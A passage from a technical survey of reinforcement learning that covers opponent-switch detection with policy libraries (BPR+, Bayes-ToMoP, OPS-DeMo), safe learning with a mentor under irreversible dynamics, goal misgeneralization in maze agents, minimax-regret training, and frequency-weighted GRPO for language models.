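| Pavlov to Bully | 2.00 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
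| Tit-for-tat to Pavlov | 3.00 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| Pavlov to tit-for-tat | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

Drift exploration gains 0.68 per round when the switch is hidden and loses about 0.03 on average in the other five cases. At these rates, it is worthwhile if hidden switches make up more than about 4.5% of all switches.

BPR+ can also detect a new opponent strategy, which it couldn't do from the belief alone. It calculates how probable the recent rewards were under each known strategy and averages this probability over seven rounds. If the average is below 0.8 for every known strategy, it starts to learn. It explores, for example with random moves, fits a model of how the opponent reacts to the last pair of moves, and calculates the best response. It then simulates the old policies against the new strategy and the new policy against the old strategies to complete the models that the belief update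 needs.

In one test, the agent knew tit-for-tat and Pavlov but not Bully. When Bully appeared at round 100, the agent took until about round 160 to learn how to play against it. When Bully came back at round 300, the agent needed about three rounds to select the right policy. In a longer test, the agent started with no knowledge of any strategy and faced a random switch in the opponent's strategy every 200 rounds. It averaged 2.17 per round, compared with 2.32 for the perfect agent.

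BPR+ still assumes that the opponent keeps the same strategy while the agent is learning. An opponent that switched every 50 rounds would never give it the 60 or so rounds it needed for Bully. The opponent in these experiments also switches at set times, whatever the agent is doing, so it isn't trying to exploit the agent.

Other methods detect switches without a library. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes one called MDP-CL, which regularly learns a new model of the opponent and compares it with the current one. If the two differ too much, MDP-CL discards both and starts again, so it can't reuse what it learned when an opponent returns to an old strategy. DriftER instead looks for changes in its own error rate. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2017) prove in *Detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* that DriftER detects switches with high probability.

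### Using the opponent's moves as evidence

BPR+ identifies the opponent from rewards alone, and sometimes many strategies give the same reward. Suppose a partner in a cooperative game has six strategies, each with one matching policy, and any mismatch earns nothing. A reward of zero rules out one strategy but doesn't distinguish between the other five, so the agent has to try its policies one by one and wastes 2.5 episodes on average before finding the right one. If the partner switches every five episodes, half of all episodes are wasted.

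The deep-network version of BPR+ also uses the other player's moves. Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents*, fit a neural network to the moves observed in the current episode and compare it with a stored network for each known strategy. The belief update gains one more factor:

new belief in τ ∝ match between the moves and τ × P(return | τ, π) × old belief in τ

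The match is closer when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks is smaller. Even if five strategies all give a return of zero, their moves usually differ, so the agent can often identify the right strategy after a single failed episode.

Zheng and colleagues tested this in two cooperative grid games, where both players have to reach their goals, and in a small soccer game. The other player had five or six strategies. The new version identified them more accurately than BPR+ in all three games. When the other player switched strategies more often, BPR+ became much less accurate, while the new version stayed fairly accurate.

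The other change speeds up learning against unknown strategies. The library is one neural network, with shared layers that process the image of the game and a separate set of output layers for each policy. To learn a new policy, the agent keeps the shared layers and trains new output layers. Starting from a single old policy sometimes worked as well, but a badly chosen one slowed learning and led the agent to explore the wrong part of the grid. This is a form of negative transfer, and it is hard to predict which old policy will cause it.

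Unlike BPR+, the new version requires the agent to observe the other player's moves. It still assumes that the other player doesn't switch strategies while the agent is learning. Zheng and colleagues leave continuously adapting opponents for future work.

### Opponents that reason about the agent

An opponent can adapt by using Bayesian Policy Reuse itself, inferring the agent's policy from the results and picking the best reply. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018) designed Bayes-ToMoP for this situation in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*. "ToM" stands for *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others believe. For example, if a soccer opponent has learned that the agent usually guards the top of the goal, it will attack the bottom, and an agent that foresees this can wait there.

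The agent keeps two beliefs. One is about which strategy the opponent is using, and the other is about which policy the opponent expects from the agent. In each episode, it goes through these steps:

1. It uses the second belief to predict the opponent's strategy, on the assumption that the opponent picks whatever looks best from its own point of view.
2. It mixes this prediction with the first belief. The prediction gets a weight c, and the first belief gets 1 − c.
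3. It plays the policy that looks best under the mixture and updates both beliefs by Bayes' rule.
4. It raises c if its recent win rate has held steady or improved, and lowers c if the win rate has fallen. If the win rate is 70% or less, it stops using the prediction, or starts again if it had already stopped.

The weight c changes quickly. It starts at 0.3, and a single increase takes it to 0.79.

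Yang and colleagues tested the method in several games, including soccer on a 7 by 7 grid, where the opponent had six fixed strategies. The table shows how often each method won. DRON is a neural network that learns several responses and mixes them.

| Method | Opponent that uses Bayesian Policy Reuse | Opponent that switches at random | Opponent that does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Policy Reuse | 49.8% | 99.4% | 66.3% |
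| DRON | 74.8% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| Deep BPR+ | 71.6% | 99.5% | 78.9% |
| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |

Bayes-ToMoP wins almost all of its games against Bayesian Policy Reuse, which wins about half of its games against itself. Against an opponent that switches at random, Bayes-ToMoP's win rate is about one percentage point lower than that of Bayesian Policy Reuse, mainly because it takes time to detect that the opponent isn't reasoning about it.

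This advantage depends on reasoning one step further than the opponent. When two copies of Bayes-ToMoP play each other, neither has an edge. Yang and colleagues expect deeper reasoners to beat shallower ones, so an opponent one step ahead could presumably exploit the agent in turn. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) lists this regress, in which each player tries to out-reason the other, as one of the two main challenges in inferring an opponent's policy. The other is that players who keep learning have no stable behaviour to infer. Random search for the poacher avoids both problems because its 22% doesn't depend on what he believes, but it also can't exploit any habits he has.

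Yang and colleagues also prove that Bayes-ToMoP identifies any strategy in its library with probability one, assuming the opponent keeps using that strategy. The proof doesn't rule out two strategies explaining the returns equally well, as Bully and tit-for-tat do when the agent always defects, and the belief may then not settle on the right one. If the opponent's strategy isn't in the library, the agent detects this from a win rate that stays low for several episodes. It then learns a new response, which again assumes that the opponent doesn't change in the meantime.

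### Detecting switches within an episode

Deep BPR+ and Bayes-ToMoP choose a policy at the start of an episode and keep it until the end. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents OPS-DeMo, which can detect a change in the opponent's strategy after any move. It keeps a running error for each known strategy. When the opponent makes a move, the error rises by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the strategy would choose that move, and then falls by an allowance for chance. The allowance lies between the average error of a player who follows the strategy and that of a player who moves at random. When the error of the assumed strategy reaches a threshold, the agent assumes instead that the opponent is using the strategy with the lowest error.

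Suppose a strategy picks one of five moves 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. A player who follows it produces an average error of 0.35 per move, and a player who moves at random produces 0.80. If the allowance gives 90% weight to the first figure and 10% to the second, it is 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.395. On average, the running error falls by 0.045 per move while the player follows the strategy and rises by 0.405 per move when the player moves at random. With a weight of 99%, it rises slightly faster, by about 0.446, but falls only a tenth as fast. The agent then detects switches a little sooner, but a few rare moves by a player still following the strategy are more likely to add up to a false alarm.

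In the test, two predators had to catch two prey at the same time, and one predator switched its target every 100 steps. The other predator averaged a reward of 90.0 per episode with OPS-DeMo and 60.1 with a single policy trained with PPO. The PPO policy ignored the partner's past moves, so the result shows that tracking the partner helps, but not that OPS-DeMo's error measure is better than others. The partner also had only two strategies, and the other predator knew both.

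In *BSI-PT*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) combine evidence from both timescales by inferring how an opponent chooses its policies from one episode to the next and tracking its policy within each episode. They report more accurate predictions than other variants of Bayesian Policy Reuse.

When an agent is unsure which opponent it faces, the best response to the most likely opponent may not have the highest expected return. Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% to three opponents. The best response to the first earns 10 against that opponent and nothing against the others, so its expected return is 4. A policy that earns 6 against all three is better, although it may not be the best response to any of them. The greedy rule in Bayesian Policy Reuse would choose this second policy, but an agent that best-responds to the most likely opponent would choose the first.

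Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, found this difference in pursuit games. Their library contains responses to evaders who reason to different depths, and the agent may change policy at every step. An agent that learned to choose policies by return did better than one that identified the evader and used the matching response. The first agent often chose a response meant for a different evader. This may be partly because switching mid-chase leads to situations that a stored policy never met in training, where even the matching response can be a poor choice. Training the identifier on its own chases narrowed but did not close the gap. Kalanther and colleagues assume that the agent knows how common each type of evader is and that the evader doesn't change during an episode, so the environment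 is still benign in two of the four senses.

The choice of training opponents also affects how well an agent adapts to a new one. In *PoolFlip* (2025), a cybersecurity game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource, agents trained against a varied pool of opponents earned an average reward of about 27 to 31. Agents trained against one best response after another earned 23.2 and adapted less well to unseen opponents.

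### Irreversible mistakes

All of these methods let the agent learn from failure. Drift exploration deliberately makes moves that look bad, and BPR+ may play at random for dozens of rounds to learn a new strategy. In a prisoner's dilemma, such moves lose the agent a few points. If a wrong move can crash a drone, the exploration that reveals a hidden switch in the opponent's strategy may also end the task.

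Library regret can hide such damage. If the baker's first routine wrecks the oven, all three routines do equally badly on the remaining mornings, so her regret on those mornings is zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) criticise other measures of regret for the same reason in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They describe a problem called "Heaven or Hell", where one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither can't tell them apart, so no method can guarantee a good result. If regret covers only the situations the agent reaches, an agent in Hell has zero regret there, because no action is better than any other.

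In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor, and at each step the agent either acts on its own or asks the mentor what to do. Its reward is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, and its goal is to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is the chance of completing the whole task without catastrophe. This is much more demanding than keeping the average loss low. With a 1% risk per step, the average loss is 0.01, but the chance of surviving 100 steps is 37%.

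Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks a mentor for help in only a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. In their construction, the possible situations lie on a line divided into many sections, and in each section one of two actions is safe. The mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent then has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. A wrong guess can carry an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

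Their positive result requires four things:

- The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks. The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it is worth little if the mentor is reckless.
- An action that is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. Formally, using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x may change the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.
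- The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary way, without catastrophes.
- The agent must be able to measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones in which it asked.

Most of the time, the agent follows an ordinary learning algorithm. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever the mentor has never chosen the agent's intended action in a situation close enough to the current one. The ordinary algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the risk of each mistake. As the task gets longer, the added risk of catastrophe over the whole task goes to zero, and so does the share of steps in which the agent asks the mentor.

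How fast this happens depends on the number of dimensions n that it takes to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the added risk over T steps shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million steps, that gives:

| Dimensions | Added risk of catastrophe | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

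These figures show only how the bounds scale, but with ten dimensions the agent would need help most of the time and would still not be safe. A robot's camera input has far more than ten dimensions, unless the robot can reduce it to a few relevant features.

The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. In a task with irreversible changes and no restarts, the agent's average reward per step approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question again goes to zero. In the comparison, the mentor starts from the same state as the agent and follows its own path, so an agent that ends up in Hell no longer counts as successful.

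An agent with a policy library could ask for help in a similar way. BPR+ already checks whether recent rewards fit any known strategy. Where mistakes are irreversible, a poor fit could prompt the agent to call a ranger instead of experimenting. But this check comes after the agent has acted, which may be too late. Plaut and colleagues' agent avoids this problem by checking the situation before each action, but it must be able to recognise an unfamiliar task by looking at it. The robot golfer could not do so because it cannot measure the distance to the hole.

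### The case for assuming a benign environment

Many environments have no opponent. A museum visitor has no reason to mislead the display, and no one sets an oven's temperature to spoil the bread. Defending against every possible opponent in these settings would reduce return without any benefit.

The poacher example shows how large this cost can be. Suppose 80% of poachers hide in one of 15 usual places out of habit. A drone that always searches those 15 finds 80% of them, while random search finds 22%. Tossing a coin before each task to decide between the two methods gives a compromise:

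| Search method | Poachers with fixed habits | Poachers who know the method |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 usual places | 80% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 51% | 11% |
| 15 random places | 22% | 22% |

Searching the usual places finds more poachers overall than searching at random, unless more than about 72% of the poachers know the method and avoid those places. By this measure, assuming a benign environment can be sensible even when some opponents are hostile.

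Some forms of protection reduce performance much less. Drift exploration lowered the score by about 0.03 points per round against opponents that didn't require it, and Bayes-ToMoP lowered the win rate by about one percentage point. Both protect only against particular kinds of opponent, whereas random search works against any poacher. A designer who knows how an opponent is likely to adapt can therefore protect against it with little loss in performance.

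The 72% threshold assumes that the share of poachers who know the method is fixed. In a real reserve, that share would probably grow, because every arrest at a usual hiding place gives the remaining poachers a reason to go elsewhere. The drone's records would show the increase late and would omit any poachers it never finds.

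## Training experiments that vary how rare a kind of task is

A single neural network trained on many tasks can also reuse old behaviour, but it stores that behaviour in its weights instead of a list of separate policies, so nobody can count the policies or look up the prior. According to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), early networks of this kind handled a new task much as Bayesian Policy Reuse does. They tried to identify which training tasks the new one resembled and then acted as if it were one of them.

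Frequency bias is easier to study in these networks because the experimenter generates the training tasks. The experimenter can make one kind of task as rare as needed, then test the trained agent on that kind alone. None of the simulations of policy libraries did this.

### The mouse and the cheese

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, train a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. Each maze is a separate task, called a level. In almost all training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner, so two goals lead to the same behaviour. The *true goal*, which earns the reward, is to reach the cheese. The *proxy goal* is to reach the corner. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in *distinguishing levels*, where the cheese is somewhere else.

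*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. For example, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner of a maze does well while the cheese is there. If the cheese is elsewhere in deployment, the mouse still finds its way to the corner but misses the cheese.

The failure is a form of frequency bias, since the mouse treats a rare kind of maze like the common kind. Unlike the robot golfer, the mouse can see exactly which task it faces, but its training gave it too little incentive to use that information.

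### Why training for the average allows this

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average return over the training levels. In practice it stops a little short of the best, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it can end with any policy whose average is within a small amount ε of the maximum. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training. Their first theorem then follows from a comparison between the mouse that always runs to the corner and the best possible mouse:

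1. When the cheese is in the corner, both take an equally short route, so the corner-runner loses nothing.
2. In a distinguishing level, the corner-runner loses at most 1, because no return is higher than that.
3. Distinguishing levels have a share of α, so the corner-runner's average loss in training is at most α.

If α is no larger than ε, the corner-runner is within ε of the best average, and training may stop there. If distinguishing levels make up a share β of deployment, and the wrong goal loses more than C in each of them, the average loss in deployment is more than β × C. For example, if distinguishing levels are 1% of training and 100% of deployment, and C is 0.9, the same policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.9 in deployment.

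The theorem shows that ordinary training can produce the agent that runs to the corner. Whether it does depends on which goal the network learns more easily, and the theorem does not account for this.

### Why minimax expected regret rules it out

*Minimax expected regret* is a training objective that doesn't use a fixed mix of levels. Regret on a level is here the full regret, measured against the optimal policy for that level, so it includes any library gap. An adversary looks at the current policy and picks the mix of levels on which its expected regret is highest. Training then looks for the policy π that makes this highest regret as low as possible:

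minimise over π: the maximum, over all distributions Λ of levels, of the expected regret of π on Λ.

The second theorem states that a policy within ε of this minimum is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever mix of levels deployment brings. The proof has three steps:

1. The mouse sees the whole maze, so a single policy can behave optimally in every level. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero.
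2. A policy within ε of that minimum has an expected regret of at most ε on the worst mix.
3. Deployment is one of the mixes that the adversary could have picked, so the regret there is at most ε too.

This argument doesn't depend on the share α, because the adversary can fill the whole mix with the distinguishing levels, however rare they are in the original training mix. The corner-runner then has a regret of more than 0.9, so training can't stop at that policy unless ε is that large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return on every possible mix must be within ε of the minimax optimum.

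For the greedy agent with two stored policies, reducing the worst-case loss raised the average loss. In principle, the mazes don't force this trade-off, because the mouse can see which kind of level it faces and act accordingly. The trade-off returns if the agent can't tell which kind of task it faces. In the lock-in example, every policy has a worst-case loss of at least 0.2 in a single episode. If the training mix also contained an easy task that the agent could do perfectly, minimax training would give the agent no incentive to reduce its loss on that task below 0.2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term for this to their bound, and point to a refined objective that keeps reducing the loss on easier tasks as well.

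It also matters that the adversary maximises regret rather than minimising return. Return is lowest in mazes where walls cut off the cheese, and a mouse can learn nothing there. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimised return, under most training mixes about 80% of the mazes it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. Mice trained this way did badly even when the cheese was in the corner. An adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing unsolvable mazes, because their regret is zero.

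### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three 13-by-13 grid worlds. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each agent on distinguishing levels. The last column of the table gives the approximate share that ordinary training needed to produce the right behaviour.

| World | Common levels | Distinguishing levels | Proxy goal | Share needed |
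|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys, even more than the chests require | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on common levels. In distinguishing levels, they reached the corner or the dish, or collected too many keys, so they had learned the wrong goal and weren't just incompetent.

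A 1% share can still amount to a lot of experience. Training in the first world lasted 200 million steps, in rounds of 128 steps with 256 mazes running in parallel. If each round used 256 new mazes, the mouse trained on about 1.6 million mazes. About 16,000 of these had the cheese away from the corner, but the mouse still went to the corner. A network trained for average performance can encounter a type of task thousands of times without learning a policy for it, while an agent that stores a policy for every type it meets may need only one long encounter.

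The alternative is *regret-based environment design*, in which a second program, the adversary, stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret for the agent to practise on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two versions. PLR can only store levels drawn from the original mix, while ACCEL also makes edited copies of stored levels, for example by moving walls. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned a common level into a distinguishing one.

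Both versions need an estimate of regret. The practical one is the highest return the agent has ever had on a level minus its current average return there. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the highest possible return exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere.

With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods produced the right behaviour at a share of 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every positive share tested, including 0.001%. By the same rough count, a 0.001% share means about 16 distinguishing mazes among the 1.6 million drawn in the first world. Once ACCEL finds one, it can fill its store with near-copies.

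The practical estimate of regret failed in the keys-and-chests environment, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. When chests are scarce, the agent seldom gets a high return by luck, so its best return so far is low. The estimated regret is therefore small even though the true regret is large, and the adversary selects other levels more often. ACCEL also copies levels, which seems to have made the problem worse by multiplying the wrong ones.

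The regret-based methods also ran the agent on levels just to estimate regret, and their training took almost twice as long. But longer training alone doesn't explain their advantage. In the dish world, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped at a share of 0.1%, but at lower shares the resulting agent was still less robust than those from most regret-based methods after 200 million steps.

These results depend on training being able to reach distinguishing levels. If the original mix contains none and edits can't create any, the adversary has none to select. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL to move the cheese freely, it prevented the failure even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. This requires a simulator that can produce the rare case and a designer who allows for it, but the designer doesn't need to know in advance which cases will matter.

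The reward must also be correct on the rare levels. A designer who has seldom thought about a situation may well have specified its reward badly. Regret-based training would then reinforce the wrong behaviour more intensively than ordinary training does.

### How salience and order change the threshold

The shares of 1% and 10% depend on the setup. In the dish world, the mouse received the position of the cheese once and the position of the dish six times, which made the dish easier to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave each position only once, even ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares. With more copies of the dish's position, ordinary training became much less robust, while the regret-based methods changed little. In an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a different game, a share of 2% was enough for ordinary training. Training is therefore most likely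 to fail on a rare type when a conspicuous feature of the common type suggests the wrong behaviour.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examine which features an agent learns. They trained 108 agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape in a maze, in one stage or in two stages with different objects. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. Agents generally followed shape more than colour, and crosses attracted them most.

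An agent first trained to reach one object still favoured that object's features after training on another, even if the second object shared none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the training order could therefore change the agent's final preferences.

Two agents that practised the same tasks equally often may still differ because they met them in a different order, so a task's share of the training mix doesn't capture this effect. Similarly, a baker who learned on fan ovens and used gas ovens only later might keep paying attention to the fan. Brown and Young deliberately used a toy setting with two training stages of equal length, so they don't show how long an early goal would persist if later training were much longer.

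### More tasks and more varied tasks

A designer can also try to improve coverage by adding more kinds of task, without knowing which will matter. This is the usual approach in *in-context reinforcement learning*, where an agent adapts to a new task while its weights stay fixed. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the network is trained to maximise return on many different MDPs, with the history of its own actions and rewards as input. On a new task, its performance improves as this history grows, as if the network were running a learning algorithm.

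How far this extends to new tasks appears to depend on how many tasks the network trained on. The agent in *Vintix* (2025) trained on 87 tasks and could not yet handle significantly new ones. It did no better than random actions on one unseen robot task, and worse than random on another. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a successor on hundreds of tasks and report clear gains on held-out tasks. They also changed the training method, so the gains can't all be attributed to the larger number of tasks.

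*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separates the number of tasks from their variety, although not for reinforcement learning. The experiment used 480 networks, with between 4 and 2,048 training tasks spread over a narrow or a wide range. Three patterns emerged:

- With few tasks, networks did badly on new tasks of any kind.
- With many tasks from a narrow range, they did well on new tasks within that range and badly outside it.
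- With many tasks from a wide range, they did well both inside and outside it.

So practice on a hundred fan ovens would prepare the baker for another fan oven, but not for a gas oven. Variety alone wasn't enough either, because networks trained on a few tasks spread over a wide range couldn't handle the tasks in between.

In reinforcement learning of language models, the evidence that variety helps is weaker. *Forge* (2026) reports that a model trained on ten kinds of optimisation problem scored 53.6 on unrelated tests, while one trained on three kinds, with 3.3 times as much data per kind, scored 53.0. The paper concludes from this difference of only 0.6 points that diversity matters more than quantity, but just splitting the training into several stages changed the same score by 0.2.

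Variety can also be a disadvantage if the agent has to keep learning after deployment. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a grid world where an agent combines objects in the right order to make a goal object. They varied the number of maps, sets of objects and recipes in a first round of training, then continued training with new ones. The more varied the first round, the less the agent's success rate dropped at the change. In a second world, where the agent pushes objects around a plane, the drop shrank from about 0.95 to about 0.5 as the number of object sets rose from 1 to 1,000.

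The benefit didn't accumulate over ten rounds. A little variety helped the agent learn each new set of tasks. With a lot of variety, its success on new sets levelled off, but its performance on old tasks kept improving even though it no longer practised them. Seth and colleagues found the same pattern with larger networks and with several methods designed for continual learning. More variety is therefore better suited to an agent that will be frozen than to one that will go on learning.

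All these experiments vary how many kinds of task there are, without making some kinds much rarer than others, so they provide evidence about coverage but little about frequency bias.

### Rare tasks in the training of language models

Language models now go through reinforcement learning on mixtures of tasks such as mathematics, programming and answering questions. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

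advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. An answer's advantage is calculated by comparing it only with other answers to the same question, so it doesn't correct for how often each kind of question comes up. Common kinds therefore supply more of the updates. *QoQ-Med* (2025) describes this problem in medical models, where a type of scan with a lot of data can dominate training at the expense of rare but clinically important ones.

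Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, trained a small model on 4,000 questions from four domains, either in equal shares or with 75% from one domain and about 8.3% from each of the others. The table gives accuracy in percent on five tests. The last column covers the three models for which the test's domain made up only about 8.3% of the training questions.

| Test | Domain at 25% | Domain at 75% | Domain at about 8.3% |
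|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 89.6 | 90.9 | 87.8 to 89.4 |
| School mathematics | 57.9 | 59.0 | 55.3 to 56.9 |
| Competition mathematics | 23.8 | 24.4 | 22.5 to 23.5 |
| General knowledge | 14.9 | 16.6 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| School science | 47.4 | 48.3 | 45.9 to 46.6 |

Accuracy fell whenever a domain's share fell, but only by 0.2 to 2.7 points, a much smaller effect than the mouse's failure in the mazes. One reason may be that 8.3% isn't very rare; ordinary training began to work in the mazes at about that share. Another may be that the domains look nothing like one another. A model that has practised mostly mathematics has no habit that would produce a plausible answer to a question about a film review, whereas running to the corner works in most mazes.

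The effect on rare cases is clearer in *TARS*, where Park, Kim and Ro (2026) trained a model to name species in photographs, first on labelled photographs and then with GRPO. On a set of squirrel photographs, GRPO raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.9% for species with more than 100 training images and lowered it from 42.9% to 42.1% for species with fewer than 20. The drop for rare species is tiny, but the pattern recurs. In 16 comparisons, which combined four data sets with four versions of the first training stage, GRPO improved performance on common species in 14 and reduced it on rare species in 13.

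Their remedy multiplies each species' advantages by a weight that is larger for rarer species and for species the model misidentified more often before GRPO. The weight never falls below one, so common species keep their normal influence. On the squirrels, this raised accuracy on rare species to 48.4% and left accuracy on common species at 88.9%. Showing the model all species equally often during GRPO raised accuracy on rare species further, to 52.4%, but accuracy on common species fell back to 86.7% and overall accuracy was slightly lower than with the weights.

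Partial correction worked best here, as it did for the prior in the two-policy example. Park and colleagues raise their weights to a power, where a power of 1 would fully offset a species' rarity, and got the best results on the squirrels with 0.75. Zhou and colleagues tried three formulas that weight a question by its domain's share p. The mildest, ln(1 + 1/p), gives a question from an 8.3% domain about three times the weight of one from a 75% domain. The other two give it about nine times the weight, which would fully offset the difference in shares. The mildest formula had the highest average accuracy for all three models in the comparison.

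It is less clear how much of the gain in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes from correcting for frequency. With the mildest weights, their small model averaged 47.8% over the four lopsided mixes, compared with 46.2% for plain GRPO. But plain GRPO reached only 46.7% even with equal shares, so part of the improvement probably comes from the method's other changes, which are giving extra weight to difficult questions and dropping the division by the standard deviation.

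Weights can't make up for missing data, either. A larger weight gives a species with fewer than 20 photographs more influence on training, but the model still has few examples to learn from. GRPO adds another problem. If all the model's answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero whatever the weight, and the model learns nothing from the question. Park and colleagues could rely on their first stage of training to reduce this problem. After that stage, 59% of questions about rare squirrels produced both right and wrong answers.

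Tasks sampled equally often can still affect training unequally. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) sampled every task equally often and measured its *gradient*, the change to the network's weights that training on the task would produce. In a mixture of three kinds of mathematics problem, the squared size of the gradient was up to 33 times larger for simple arithmetic than for the others, which is like training on arithmetic with steps almost six times as long.

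Arithmetic had large gradients but improved least after the first half of training, so a large gradient didn't mean that the model had a lot to gain. When Wu and colleagues gave more training to tasks with larger gradients, their largest model's average accuracy on the three kinds of problem fell from 69.7% to 66.0%. They couldn't explain the imbalance in gradients by rewards, advantages or the length of the texts. An experimenter who sets only each task's share of training therefore doesn't fully control how much that task shapes the network.

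### Giving more weight to the worst tasks

The weights in these experiments depend at least partly on how often a task occurs. Other training objectives depend only on how badly the agent does. Early examples come from *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020) presents a method that trains for the single worst task instead of the average. It did better than the standard method on the worst task and when the mix of tasks changed after training.

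*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) trains agents to maximize their average return over the tasks where they do worst, such as the worst 5%. This objective, called the conditional value at risk, lies between the average over all tasks and the return on the single worst task. If an agent does worst on a type that makes up 0.1% of tasks, that type gets 2% of the weight in the worst-5% objective, compared with 0.1% in an ordinary average. A minimax objective could give it all the weight. The most direct method of optimizing the conditional value at risk failed to learn at all in several simulated control problems. A second method, designed to use data more efficiently, made returns more robust and in some problems also raised the average.

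The right amount of protection depends on how much deployment will differ from training, which the designer may not know in advance. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train several agents, each for a different degree of change in the task distribution, and choose among them at deployment. These agents form a small policy library and differ in how much they rely on the task frequencies seen in training.

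In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test with language models. They trained a model on arithmetic, logic and pattern puzzles, and first tried giving more weight to whichever kind had the lowest reward. Nearly all the weight went to one kind until another became the worst, and the model almost stopped practising the arithmetic puzzles. The weight concentrates like this because of the objective: for any fixed policy, the worst mix of tasks consists entirely of the task with the lowest reward.

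The method raises a task's weight if its reward is low or improving slowly. It then keeps drawing questions until each task has supplied its intended share of useful ones, which are those the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. Without this step, a task could have a large weight and still contribute little, as the pattern puzzles did, because most of its questions produced no advantage.

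With nine tasks, three difficulties of each puzzle, the strongest setting raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 percentage points over GRPO and by 6 points over a version of GRPO that discards useless questions. But the more Ramesh and colleagues emphasised the worst task, the lower the average accuracy became. This conflict probably comes from the limited amount of training, since practice on one puzzle takes time away from the others. It doesn't come from uncertainty about the task, unlike the conflict for the agent with two stored policies, because the model can identify which puzzle it faces.

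When the model trained on one kind of puzzle after another, the best sequence reached 41.1% on the worst task, compared with 46.3% for joint training with the adaptive weights. The model tended to forget the earlier puzzles, and the result depended on the order.

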